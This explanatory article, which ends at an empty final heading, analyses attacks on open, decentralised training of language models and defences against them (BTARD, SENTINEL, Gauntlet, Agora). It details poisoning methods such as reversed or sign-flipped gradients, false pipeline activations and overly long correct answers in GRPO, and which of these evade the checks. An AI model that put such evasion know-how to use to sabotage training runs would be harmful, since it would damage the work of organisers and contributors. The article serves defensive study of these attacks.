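Clipping limits the damage from false gradients at each step, and bans limit the number of steps. If each step has m validators, the chance that an honest one checks a particular attacker is about

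m(1 − δ)/n

An attacker therefore sends n/(m(1 − δ)) false gradients on average before being banned. With 7 attackers among 16 peers and one validator, that is about 28 each, or about 200 in total. The total is the same for a run of a thousand steps or a million. These attackers can't create a lasting error floor, because that requires an attack that never stops.

A subtle false gradient is as likely to be caught as an obvious one. The 0.6 reversal that SafeguardSGD missed would fail a hash comparison as surely as a gradient multiplied by a thousand. Attackers can last for more steps by cheating less often, but they send the same number of false gradients on average before being caught.

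For a target gradient size ε, Gorbunov and colleagues prove that the number of steps is at most about

σ²/(nε⁴) + δnσ²/(mε²)

leaving out constants and a term that neither noise nor attackers affect. The first term is the cost of an honest run, and the second is the cost of the attack. Their ratio is proportional to ε², so each time the organisers halve the target, the attack's relative cost falls to a quarter. In a long enough run, it becomes negligible. By contrast, the factors 1 + δn and 1 + δ²n stay the same however small the target is.

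This bound applies if all the peers know how many attackers are active at each step, which Gorbunov and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Without that knowledge, the bound's attack term is n times as large. The proof for this case also assumes that clipping is off, so it relies only on the checks and bans. Both proofs assume that at most about a tenth of the peers are attackers, a far smaller share than in the experiments.

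### The image experiments

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, each computing gradients from 8 pictures. Seven peers were attackers. They behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then attacked at every step until the others banned them, and never reported one another when they served as validators. The paper tested six kinds of attack:

- reversed gradients, multiplied by 1,000
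- large vectors in one random direction that all the attackers shared, also multiplied by 1,000
- gradients computed from wrongly labelled pictures
- gradients from 1,000 steps earlier
- inner-product manipulation (IPM) with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.6, where ε here is the attack's scale
- ALIE

The researchers left out a length check so they could test the clipping, because the check would have caught the first two attacks immediately. They tried a high threshold, τ = 10, which clips almost nothing in normal training, and a low one, τ = 1, which clips about half of the vectors.

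With the low threshold and one validator, the run recovered from every attack except ALIE. Recovering from ALIE took two validators. The run was more vulnerable to the very large vectors when the threshold was high, and to ALIE when it was low. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. Most of the attacks defeated the defences that don't ban anyone, including centred clipping on a trusted server and the geometric median.

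Without attackers, BTARD was about as accurate as plain averaging. After 25,000 steps, its accuracy was 0.6 per cent worse at τ = 1 and 0.1 per cent better at τ = 10. The coordinate-wise median didn't converge even without an attack. This supports the suspicion that the median did poorly in the comparison by Allen-Zhu and colleagues more because each gradient came from only 10 pictures than because of the attackers.

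Starting the attack at step 10,000 made no significant difference. One validator was enough at either threshold when the attackers cheated only once in ten steps, or when there were three of them instead of seven.

These results suggest that the slowdown is small for a long run. Even if the attack had erased everything the model had learned, the peers would have lost about 1,150 of 25,000 steps, or 5 per cent. An attack at step 10,000 could in principle erase much more progress, but organisers can limit the loss by saving copies of the model and restoring one.

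### The language-model experiments

The second test used ALBERT-large, a language model that reuses the same weights in all its layers, which reduces the data sent over the network. Sixteen machines trained it on text from Wikipedia. Seven of them attacked, starting at step 1,000 in some runs and step 5,000 in others, and each step had one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered much faster than it would have by starting again. It recovered faster with the low clipping threshold. Without attacks, the loss was at most 1.3 per cent higher than with plain averaging.

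Gorbunov and colleagues left out delayed gradients because that attack had done little harm. They also left out ALIE and IPM because the attackers would have had to exchange extra gradients at every step, which is hard to do efficiently over a real network. So they never tested the language model against the attack that had required a second validator.

In a larger test, 31 of 64 machines were attackers and each step had four validators. The attackers used the shared random direction in one run and reversed gradients in another. The honest machines banned all 31 attackers in 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original course after about 150.

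The table compares these reports with estimates calculated from the chance of an honest check, assuming that each attacker's chance stays the same throughout.

| Peers | Attackers | Validators | Chance of an honest check per step | Average steps until one attacker's ban | Average steps until the last ban | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 1 | 3.5% | 28 | 73 | usually within 150 |
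| 16 | 7 | 2 | 7.0% | 14 | 36 | usually within 150 |
| 64 | 31 | 4 | 3.2% | 31 | 123 | 100–150 |

The estimates fit well. With one validator, all seven attackers should be gone within 150 steps in about 97 per cent of runs. But the proof assumes that the random draw skips peers already out, so the remaining attackers should face more frequent checks as the run goes on. That would shorten the averages for one and four validators to about 37 and 51 steps. If the experiments drew validators this way, the larger experiment took two to three times as long as expected, and the reason isn't clear.

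### What checking and banning cost

A validator doesn't compute a new gradient, so using two of 16 peers as validators removes an eighth of the gradient computing at every step. If noise limits the speed of training, the run needs about 1.14 times as many steps even when nobody attacks.

Organisers of a long run could check much less. If a tenth of the peers are hostile and validators use 1 per cent of the computing power, an attacker sends about 111 false gradients on average before being banned. The right amount of checking depends on how much harm those gradients can do and how long the run will last. In the ALBERT test, centred clipping itself added less than 3 per cent to the time per step, or 4 per cent during an attack.

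Validators need access to the data their targets used. This works for public text or pictures, but it rules out hospitals or phone users who join a shared run to keep their data private.

Peers must also be able to reproduce a gradient exactly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different models of GPU (the processors that do most of the computation in training) often add in different orders, and two runs on the same GPU model sometimes do too. Any difference changes the hash, which would make an honest peer look guilty. After an accusation, peers with different hardware might also disagree about whom to ban. The machines in the 16-peer ALBERT test all had the same model of GPU.

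Organisers could insist on identical hardware and on software that always adds numbers in the same order, but this would exclude many volunteers and may slow the calculation. They could instead compare the gradients themselves and allow small differences, though validators would then need the whole gradient and not just its hash. Attackers could cheat within this allowance, but the allowance could be very small. If it is a thousandth of a gradient's length and the noise is ten times as large as the true gradient, each attacker can shift its gradient by only about 1 per cent of the true gradient's length.

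The rules for banning also give attackers a new way to slow the run. Some offences, such as failing to send a peer a slice, are visible only to that peer. BTARD therefore lets any peer remove any other without proof if it leaves too. Each use removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, so attackers can't gain a majority this way. But seven attackers among 16 peers could remove seven of the nine honest ones, leaving two. If noise limits the speed of training, the run would then need about eight times as many steps as it would with 16 honest peers. Ten attackers among 100 could leave 80 honest peers, and the run would need 1.25 times as many steps as with 100. If the attackers were simply banned, the run would need 1.8 times as many steps in the first case and 1.1 times in the second, because it would still lose their computing. The experiments covered only false gradients, not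 this tactic.

Bans also don't stop attackers from delaying every step by sending correct gradients just before the deadline.

### When attackers change their names

Both methods need contributors to keep the same identities. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that SafeguardSGD can tolerate some swapping between attackers and honest contributors if the server periodically clears its records and readmits everybody. In their test, the server reset every six epochs, or about 3,000 steps, and accuracy stayed high under ALIE. If the server needs up to 150 steps to catch the attackers each time, they are active for at most 5 per cent of the run. But an attacker who could rejoin under a new name straight after each removal would have a clean record each time and could attack almost continuously.

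BTARD faces the same problem in an open run, so Gorbunov and colleagues propose a trial period for newcomers. A new peer computes gradients and publishes their hashes, but the other peers don't use its gradients, and it can't combine slices or act as a validator. It becomes a full member after validators have approved its work a set number of times. A single missing or false hash during the trial gets it banned, and the number of newcomers on trial can't exceed half the number of full members.

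Under this rule, fake identities take a lot of computing power to maintain. Suppose an attacker with one GPU divides its work equally between two identities and sends made-up hashes for the steps it skips. If A is 10, each identity passes all ten checks with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The attacker does better by using the GPU to do all the work for one identity. The number of identities it can maintain is therefore roughly proportional to its computing power, although attackers gain a little by approving one another's work without checking it.

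A banned attacker can earn a new identity, so the total damage is no longer finite. But it must pass A checks to get back in, and one honest check after that is enough to ban it again. So on average, it works honestly for about A steps for every step it attacks. With A = 100, it attacks in about 1 per cent of steps. Gorbunov and colleagues call the entry rule a heuristic, and their convergence proofs don't cover it.

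Honest newcomers must do the same work. With 16 peers, two validators and A = 100, a newcomer computes about 800 gradients that nobody uses, and with 100 peers it computes 5,000. A volunteer whose connection fails once may have to start again. The rule suits machines that stay for weeks much better than the idle home computers that open projects often hope to recruit.

Another approach catches attackers within a single step, so their history doesn't matter. Konstantinidis and colleagues have a trusted server give each piece of work to several contributors and compare their answers. In their scheme, Aspis, every possible group of, say, three contributors receives its own piece. An honest contributor can disagree with at most f others, where f is the number of attackers, so the server knows that anyone who disagrees with more is an attacker. Aspis works even if the attackers change at every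 step, although groups that consist mostly of attackers can still get false gradients through. A variant, Aspis+, found all the attackers within about five steps when they were chosen at random, colluded little, and changed only every few steps. But with groups of three, every calculation is done three times, which leaves the run with only a third of its computing power even when nobody attacks.

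## What changes when the model is split up or trained by reinforcement learning?

The defences described so far combine or compare gradients from contributors who each hold the whole model, as the machines in the ALBERT tests did. In pipeline training, each contributor holds only one stage, or group of layers. In reinforcement learning, contributors may exchange written answers instead of gradients. Both arrangements let an attacker slow the run through messages that robust averaging doesn't cover.

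### One false message in a pipeline

Suppose 128 contributors train a model in eight pipelines of 16 stages each. Activations, the numbers each stage computes from its input, pass forward through the stages, and gradients pass back. The eight contributors at each stage then average the gradients of their shared parameters, and organisers can use a robust rule for this average.

When a model is split into 16 stages, each run by a different contributor, one attacker can corrupt the work of the others. If the contributor at stage 5 sends false activations, stages 6 to 16 work on false inputs, and the gradients that return to all 16 stages are wrong too. The 15 honest contributors then submit bad gradients, and a defence that bans outliers may ban them.

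A few attackers can corrupt most pipelines this way. If a tenth of contributors are attackers and they are placed at random, a pipeline of 16 contributors has only a 19 per cent chance of containing no attackers. When attackers make up more than about 4 per cent of contributors, most pipelines contain at least one, so robust rules no longer have the honest majority they require.

Organisers can't take a median of the activations either, because contributors at the same stage are processing different texts. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* that most projects had the resources for only one pipeline, which left nothing to compare. A stage that received all zeros had to process them as normal input.

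Lu and colleagues proposed having a second machine repeat each calculation. This catches any tampering, but Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that the defence alone would halve training speed, from 12,966 to 6,483 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

### How SENTINEL checks messages

In March 2026, Dolatabadi and colleagues, at Pluralis Research, proposed a statistical check called SENTINEL. All messages between stages pass through verifiers, which are inexpensive machines without GPUs that the organisers trust. The verifiers do the following:

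1. They keep a running average of the activations at each stage, and another of the gradients.
2. They measure how far each new message lies from the running average in four ways: the average difference between entries, the distance after standardising both vectors, the share of entries with opposite signs, and the difference between the two distributions of values.
3. They flag a message if any of these measurements is too far from its recent median. The limit is a multiple of the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of recent measurements. The multiple starts at 1.5 or 3, depending on the set-up, and the verifiers adjust it to keep false alarms near a chosen rate.
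4. They warn the verifiers further along to disregard any anomalies that follow from a flagged message. On the way back, they send the running average of the gradients instead of the real ones.

The last step protects honest contributors further down the pipeline. The running average also matters. In a test with activations from 100 steps earlier, verifiers compared messages only with the current average, and fewer than a quarter of the contributors they caught were attackers. The final loss was 6.25, compared with 3.83 when the verifiers used running averages.

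### What the attacks did

The main tests trained a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, for 5,000 steps with the 128-contributor layout above. Two of the eight contributors at each attacked stage were hostile, and a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. They used seven kinds of attack:

- a constant vector, either all zeros or all ones
- random values
- scaling, in these tests by −1
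- flipping randomly chosen signs
- adding random noise
- sending values from 100 steps earlier
- "invisible noise", modelled on ALIE, which replaces the message with its mean plus noise scaled to its normal spread

The table gives results on C4, a collection of web text, where the loss without an attack was 3.82. F1 combines the share of attackers that SENTINEL flagged with the share of those it flagged that were attackers, and a perfect score is 100.

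| Attack | Activations: loss without checks | Activations: F1 | Gradients: loss without checks | Gradients: F1 | Gradients: loss with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 11.76 | 100 | 3.94 | 100 | 3.83 |
| All ones | 7.78 | 100 | 10.63 | 94 | 3.82 |
| Random values | 7.78 | 100 | 9.60 | 100 | 3.82 |
| Scaling by −1 | 4.11 | 100 | 3.89 | 0 | 3.89 |
| 1% random signs | 4.67 | 100 | 3.98 | 0 | 3.99 |
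| 10% random signs | 4.62 | 100 | 3.99 | 0 | 3.98 |
| 30% random signs | 4.57 | 94 | 3.93 | 0 | 3.94 |
| 100-step delay | 7.68 | 94 | 10.16 | 100 | 3.83 |
| Added noise | 3.89 | 88 | 10.81 | 100 | 3.83 |
| Invisible noise (99%) | 7.68 | 100 | 4.18 | 88 | 3.94 |

A model that guessed evenly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary would have a loss of 11.76. Losses near 7.7 probably mean that the model had learned little more than how common each token is. These runs failed outright even though they used AdamW, a variant of the adaptive optimiser Adam.

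Invisible noise harms activations nearly as much as random values do, probably because it erases the information they carry about the text. The original ALIE instead shifts honest values slightly in a constant direction. The sign-flipping results are harder to explain, since flipping 1 per cent of the signs did more damage than flipping 30 per cent or all of them.

With SENTINEL, every run under an activation attack ended with a loss between 3.81 and 3.84. SENTINEL usually banned an attacker within about seven steps.

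### Are the missed attacks harmless?

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks too subtle to detect have a negligible effect on training. Across more than 75 set-ups, SENTINEL tended to catch the most damaging attacks. But on C4 it caught none of the attackers who reversed their gradients or flipped some of the signs, and those runs ended with losses 0.07 to 0.17 above normal.

A gap of 0.17 is large in these tests. On FineWeb, another set of web text, increasing the model from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters lowered the loss by 0.17 without an attack. Flipping 1 per cent of gradient signs raised the smaller model's loss by 0.16, almost as much as making the model about seven times as large had lowered it. This comparison somewhat understates the benefit of a larger model, because 5,000 steps is a very short run for a model of 4 billion parameters.

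How much an attack slows training depends on how fast the loss is falling. If doubling the length of such a short run lowers the loss by about 0.3 (a guess), the missed attacks on C4 slow training by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5. That is significant, but less than the factor of 2 from repeating every calculation.

The attacks that SENTINEL misses can also lead it to flag honest contributors. Judging by the detection scores for the 1 per cent sign attack on OpenWebText, a third dataset, SENTINEL caught 4 of 24 attackers and wrongly flagged 29 honest contributors. The final loss was 3.99 with SENTINEL and 3.96 without it.

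Reversed gradients probably escape detection because gradients at a given stage average close to zero, so a reversed gradient is about as far from the running average as the original. Activations have a steadier average, so reversed activations are easy to detect.

The theory behind the claim has a gap. The proof assumes that changing a message by an amount ε changes its test score by at most a constant times ε. This implies that small changes escape detection, but the convergence theorem needs the converse, that every change that escapes detection is small. Reversing a gradient changes it by twice its own length, and SENTINEL did not detect the reversal on any of the three datasets.

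Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how SENTINEL worked. These attackers maintained their own running averages and drifted towards a fixed target. SENTINEL caught all of them, but they could have avoided detection simply by reversing their gradients.

### Counting false alarms

Even a low rate of false alarms adds up. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of flagging an honest contributor, 100 honest contributors produce an average of one false alarm per step, and at least one of them is flagged in 63 per cent of steps. SENTINEL applies four measures to both activations and gradients, so a 1 per cent rate for each measure could produce up to eight false alarms per step.

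SENTINEL therefore bans a contributor after five violations, and removes one violation from the count after every 100 clean steps in a row. It bans a contributor immediately only for a deviation 100 times above the threshold. The table shows how long an honest contributor would last on average under the five-violation rule, assuming that false alarms are independent.

| Chance of a false alarm per step | Ban at the first alarm | Five violations with forgiveness |
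|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 steps | about 10 million steps |
| 1% | 100 steps | about 880 steps |
| 5% | 20 steps | about 100 steps |

The counter almost eliminates wrongful bans when honest contributors are flagged at 0.1 per cent of steps, but at 1 per cent, violations typically build up faster than clean periods remove them. The main tests aimed for a rate of 0.01 per cent for activations and 0.1 per cent for gradients, while other set-ups aimed for as much as 5 per cent. Some of those runs still had no wrongful bans, possibly because a separate rule can keep the thresholds a minimum distance from the median.

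Alarms also waste work, because when a message is flagged, much of its pipeline receives stand-in gradients for that step. If each of 16 contributors has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, false alarms affect about 15 per cent of a pipeline's batches.

False alarms may not be independent in practice. When several attacks took place at once during training on C4, three of the eight contributors at each attacked stage were hostile. The scores imply that SENTINEL caught 36 of the 39 attackers and wrongly flagged seven honest contributors. The final loss was still 3.83.

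### Scale and assumptions

The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and 176 contributors trained it in eight pipelines of 22 stages. SENTINEL caught 69 per cent of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack. The contributors were all simulated on eight GPUs.

SENTINEL's results were less consistent in other tests. With 256 simulated contributors and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it caught only a quarter of the attackers who added noise to activations. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model and attacks that used delayed activations, it caught every attacker, but only 37.5 per cent of the contributors it flagged were attackers. Attackers made up 37.5 per cent of each attacked stage, so flagging every contributor in those stages would have given the same result.

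A more realistic test used SWARM, the system for training over unreliable connections, with 128 contributors on rented cloud machines. Attackers disrupted the run without SENTINEL, but training continued normally with it.

All of these results depend on several assumptions:

- The organisers control the verifiers, and all messages between stages pass through them.
- Honest contributors run the first stage and the last two.
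- Only honest contributors take part in the warm-up. This lasted 1,000 steps, a fifth of each main run, but would be a much smaller share of a long one.
- Attackers make up less than half of every stage.

The last assumption is hard to guarantee when stages are small. If a quarter of contributors are attackers and organisers assign all contributors at random to 16 stages of eight, the chance that attackers make up at least half of some stage is about 86 per cent. If a tenth are attackers, the chance is about 8 per cent. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for a safe number of attackers, but at 95 per cent confidence it gives a negative number for this layout. They avoided the problem in their experiments by placing the same number of attackers at each attacked stage.

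Banning contributors can also slow a pipeline, because a pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage. If a stage loses three of its eight contributors and nobody replaces them, the run takes 1.6 times as long. This matters less when plenty of volunteers are available, because SWARM can send work to other machines.

### Correct answers that are too long

After a language model has learned from ordinary text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good answers. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question and a program scores them, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. An answer with reward r has the "advantage"

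(r − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

where the mean and standard deviation are for all the answers to that question. If 3 of 12 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. It applies the same advantage to every word, so a correct answer also reinforces any unnecessary text it contains.

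Answers are short pieces of text, so contributors can easily share them over the internet. Each contributor scores everyone's answers and updates its own copy of the model. In the basic version nobody sends gradients, so defenses that take the median of contributors' gradients or clip them don't apply.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested an attack that uses long but correct answers. Four contributors, one of them an attacker, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. The attacker had the model answer each question 80 times and submitted the longest answer among those with the highest reward. Within 100 updates, the honest contributors' models were writing answers more than twice as long as normal.

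In this set-up, the attacker generates almost seven times as many answers per question as an honest contributor, who writes 12. It doesn't need the answer key, because it can assume that the most common result among its attempts is correct.

Blagoev and colleagues describe the damage as a higher cost of running the finished model, and they measure the length of answers rather than training time. But longer answers should also slow training. If writing answers takes 70 per cent of the time for each update, doubling their length makes the update take 1.7 times as long. Learning from longer answers also takes more time, so training could take nearly twice as many hours for about the same number of steps.

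A correctness check can't stop this attack, because the answers are correct. Blagoev and colleagues tried two further defences:

- The first rejects an answer if any token is not among the 50 that the current model considers most likely at that point. The attacker's answers come from that same model, so they pass.
- The second asks a separate language model to look for errors and irrelevant material. A long but valid solution may contain neither.

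The second defence also has drawbacks. In one test, the judging model accepted only 75 per cent of the good solutions. At that rate, contributors would need to write about 1.3 times as many answers to end up with the same number of good ones. The judging model also had 14 billion parameters, over nine times as many as the model being trained, so judging an answer could take more computation than writing it.

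Blagoev and colleagues suggest limiting the length of answers to suit the task. A strict limit is safe for easy questions, but could cut off honest answers to hard ones. Organisers could also give each contributor a random seed and require software that reproduces every answer exactly. Other contributors could then check that an answer matches its seed, so the attacker couldn't generate 80 answers and choose the longest. This works only if all contributors use the same model.

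### Filtering updates to a language model

When contributors can hold a whole language model, a server can still filter their updates. In *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2026) tested several filters with 30 contributors and models of 410 million to 1 billion parameters, though they were studying watermarks rather than sabotage. Two contributors trained on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would later show whether a model had learned from their data. The server tried to remove the watermark by filtering out their updates.

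The RandEigen filter, which looks for outliers along randomly chosen directions, removed the existing watermarks. But Huang and colleagues made watermarked updates resemble honest ones while keeping a small, consistent signal, and this watermark survived RandEigen in all six combinations of model and dataset. An attacker could try to hide harmful updates in the same way, but would need a stronger effect, because a watermark can be detectable without slowing training.

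In the experiments, filtering also harmed training when there was no saboteur. RandEigen raised the final loss by 0.003 to 0.066 compared with plain averaging when two contributors used an ordinary watermark. When contributors' data differed widely, RandEigen discarded every update in some rounds, so those rounds made no progress.

RandEigen also filtered out contributors whose data merely came from a different source. In one test, two contributors used text written by a language model, while the others used text written by people. The language model's text carried a watermark that hardly changes its statistics. RandEigen removed about 97 per cent of the two contributors' updates, averaged over the layers of the model being trained. When everyone used text from the same language model, it removed only about 41 per cent.

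These runs also combined an adaptive optimiser with compressed updates that covered many steps. On one dataset, each contributor trained only a small set of added parameters, which makes updates much smaller, and reported after about 40 steps. The server then applied the filtered result with Adam. The models still trained well, but nobody tried to slow them down. This combination might help an attacker, because Adam enlarges small updates that keep the same direction, including a bias that has passed the filter.

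## Could the organisers of an open training run tell sabotage from ordinary trouble?

Baruch and colleagues thought sabotage was a poor goal for an attacker, partly because organisers would notice it. They suggest that organisers could then look for the culprits by blocking one subset of contributors after another and watching how training changes.

Organisers could block some contributors and check whether training speeds up. This could work if an attack has plainly stopped the run, but it's much harder if the run is merely slow. Suppose 10 of 100 contributors reverse their gradients, so that a plain average leaves 0.8 of the normal step. Blocking ten contributors at random removes one attacker on average, and the step stays at 0.8. Blocking one attacker raises it to 0.82, while blocking one honest contributor leaves it just under 0.80. To test everyone individually, the organisers would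 have to detect a 2.5 per cent difference in the rate of progress up to a hundred times, and attackers could behave honestly during the tests.

The organisers must also notice that the run is slow, usually without an honest run to compare it with. Suppose doubling the length of a long run lowers the final loss by 0.05. If an attack makes the run need 20 per cent more steps and the organisers don't extend it, its final loss is only about 0.013 too high. For a 10 per cent slowdown, the difference is about 0.007. A poorly chosen learning rate or slightly worse training text could easily raise the loss by as much.

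### What ordinary trouble looks like

Things go wrong even when one company owns every machine. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Most came from faulty GPUs or memory. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite these figures as an example of failures in data centres, where spare machines and frequent saving of the model let a run recover. Agora is Pluralis Research's system for pipeline training on other people's machines. In May and June 2026, 330 contributor machines helped to train Pluralis-8B, a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, and the researchers recorded several kinds of trouble in that run and in smaller tests:

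- **Software design.** In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, the software could send the backward pass to a different machine from the one that had done the forward pass. The two machines' parameters differed slightly, and by step 8,000 the loss was about 0.4 higher than with matched passes.
- **Slow connections.** The contributors with the longest network delays processed about 40 per cent fewer batches than those with the shortest, partly because they also tended to have weaker GPUs.
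- **Unexplained timeouts.** Contributors often missed the 150-second limit for averaging their parameters. Slow uploads alone didn't explain this, and the researchers suspect broken connections, departures and irregular network delays.
- **Mass departures.** Many contributors left at once near step 40,000, which disturbed the loss for a few thousand steps. The researchers list an operator's decision to withdraw, an outage at a hosting company and a network fault as possible causes.

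The software flaw did more than twice as much harm as any attack that SENTINEL missed on C4, although the models and run lengths differed. An attacker could also imitate the other three problems by answering late, dropping connections or withdrawing many machines at once.

### Tests that separate the causes

The table lists some signs of trouble and the tests that could help to explain them.

| What organisers see | Possible innocent cause | Attack that looks similar | Useful test |
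|---|---|---|---|
| The loss jumps | Unusual text or too high a learning rate | A very large false update | Repeat the steps from a saved model on trusted machines |
| The loss levels off early | Too high a learning rate for late training | A small push in the same direction at every step | Lower the learning rate on a copy of the run |
| One contributor's results are wrong | A faulty GPU or outdated software | False updates | Recompute the results elsewhere |
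| Steps take longer | A slow connection | Deliberate delay | Shorten the deadline |
| Many contributors vanish | An outage at a hosting company | Coordinated withdrawal | Compare the machines' owners and hosts |

An especially informative check is to repeat part of the run on trusted machines, using the same data and starting from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). If the loss jumps again, the data or the settings are probably to blame. If it doesn't, organisers can suspect the contributors. Pluralis saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, about every seven hours. But it owned only 4 of the roughly 15 machines in each middle stage, so repeating those steps on its own machines could take almost four times as long.

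A successful repair doesn't always reveal the cause. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model whose loss began to level off late in training. Reducing one of its two learning rates from 1 to 0.65 helped. This suggests the problem was noise, because a lower learning rate doesn't remove the error floor that a constant push creates. But the repair would have helped whether the noise came from normal training or from attackers sending random vectors.

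A reference run on trusted machines can show whether open participation slows training. Avraham and colleagues trained one with the same data, compression and averaging method as the open Pluralis-8B run. The reference run reached a slightly lower loss than the open run, and they attribute the gap to mixed hardware, incomplete averaging, and machines joining and leaving. A mild attack could also have contributed to the gap without anyone noticing. The reference run stopped after 27,000 steps, so the open run's last 33,000 steps have no comparison.

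A full reference run takes about as much compute as training the model centrally. A smaller one can reveal bad settings with little compute, but the contributors under suspicion don't take part in it. Organisers could instead predict the loss curve from small runs or from an honest early phase, such as the first 5,000 steps of Pluralis-8B, which used only Pluralis machines. To detect the 20 per cent slowdown in the earlier example, they would have to predict the loss to within about 0.01.

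Removing suspects works best when organisers have a record of who failed. In one Agora test, the researchers made some machines fail repeatedly during averaging. Progress nearly stopped while fewer than about 85 per cent of the expected machines completed each round, then resumed once the faulty machines were gone. The software could detect which machines had missed a round, but a saboteur who completes every round and sends false parameters leaves no such record.

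Even recomputing a contributor's work can't show intent, because a faulty GPU and a dishonest owner can send the same wrong numbers. An attacker might also control only the connection between an honest contributor and the server, as Baruch and colleagues point out. Identical false updates from several machines would be better evidence of sabotage, as would errors that begin just after a trial period ends. Organisers can remove a machine without knowing the cause, but they need to know it before readmitting the machine, since an honest owner may be able to fix the problem.

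### How Covenant-72B scored its contributors

Covenant-72B was open to anyone who could supply the expected eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, runs on Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pays contributors in its own tokens. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how a "validator", a participant that judges other people's updates, uses it:

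1. The validator checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and that each sender's model is close to its own. Each failure cuts part of the sender's score by a quarter.
2. For a few contributors in each round, it measures how much their update lowers the loss on random training data, much as Zeno does.
3. It ranks these contributors against one another and updates a long-term rating for each, because the raw measurements vary greatly between rounds.
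4. It compares each update's effect on the sender's assigned data with its effect on other data. Someone who trained on the assigned data should usually do better on it.
5. It selects the updates from the contributors with the highest scores. Everyone then scales these to comparable lengths and averages them.

The fourth check targets two ways of earning tokens without doing the work. A contributor could copy someone else's update before the round closes, or register under several names and submit the same update for each. The payment formula also discourages splitting machines among many names, because rewards grow with the square of the score. If scores are proportional to computing power and the lowest score is near zero, one contributor with ten GPUs earns ten times as much as ten contributors with one GPU each earn combined.

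Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet can miss malicious behavior, and that a bad update can enter the average before the sender's score falls. In an earlier run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, validators scored only 5 contributors per round, while 15 updates entered each average. An attacker could also mix a little harm into useful work and still score well enough to be selected.

In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 contributors submitted updates in each round and 16.9 had theirs used, so about 31 per cent of updates went unused. Lidin and colleagues (2026) don't say how many updates failed a check, scored poorly or looked like copies. They allowed at most 20 updates per round, which accounts for some of the exclusions, but about three of those places stayed empty on average, so the limit was probably not the only reason.

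The researchers compared Covenant-72B with other models on benchmarks, not with a matched central training run. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it scored 67.1 per cent, compared with 65.5 for K2, a centrally trained model with 65 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6, compared with 82.9 for K2. The models had different training data and methods, as the researchers note, so these scores can't rule out a 10 or 20 per cent slowdown.

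The 1.2-billion-parameter run did have a centrally trained reference to compare its loss with, but contributors could process more data than the reference did. The open run learned faster during the first half, which Lidin and colleagues (2025) take as a sign that contributors did extra work or tuned their settings. Extra work could hide the damage from an attack. Tuning could also be a way to game the rewards, because Gauntlet pays for an immediate fall in loss even if the same settings slow later progress. The final benchmark scores were close to the reference's, but this doesn't show whether extra work hid an attack or contributors gamed the rewards.

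### How Agora admitted its contributors

Agora relies more on screening machines before they join. A central service checks each machine's hardware, connection, identity and software, including whether the owner has altered the program. It then issues a credential that the machine must renew regularly. A newly admitted machine whose copy of the model is out of date spends 500 steps, about seven hours, catching up before its parameters are included in the average.

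Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself, and only its machines computed the averages. But these were plain weighted averages, and the researchers don't describe any scoring of the parameters that contributors sent, so an attacker who got past the software check might have been able to do considerable damage.

The service refused 99.98 per cent of 3.33 million requests to join. It made 89 per cent of these refusals because the run, which took at most about 60 contributors at a time, was full. Another 10.5 per cent were for malformed requests, and all other reasons, including altered or outdated software, made up less than 0.5 per cent. Many machines sent thousands of requests, so counting internet addresses is more informative. Of 612 addresses, 208 (34 per cent) gained entry at least once.

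### Runs with approved contributors

INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience accepted only approved participants. The table compares them with the two open runs.

| Run | Parameters | Who could join | Main safeguard | Share left out | Comparison with central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Anyone with enough GPUs | Scoring of updates | 31% of active contributors per round | Benchmarks only |
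| Pluralis-8B on Agora | 8.6 billion | Anyone with a suitable machine, if there was room | Checks at admission | 66% of addresses never admitted | Loss slightly higher than in a matched run |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Approved participants | Approval in advance | not given | Benchmarks only |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | Approved participants | Approval in advance | not given | Benchmarks only |

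The figures for the last two runs come from Lidin and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which gives no rejection rates or loss curves for them. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 per cent on MMLU, and a checkpoint from Psyche Consilience's first run scored 24.2 per cent, about the same as guessing. The runs used different data and training methods, so we can't tell from the scores whether approving participants helped or hurt. Even so, these results show that a poor score isn't evidence of infiltration by strangers.

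### Has anyone sabotaged these runs?

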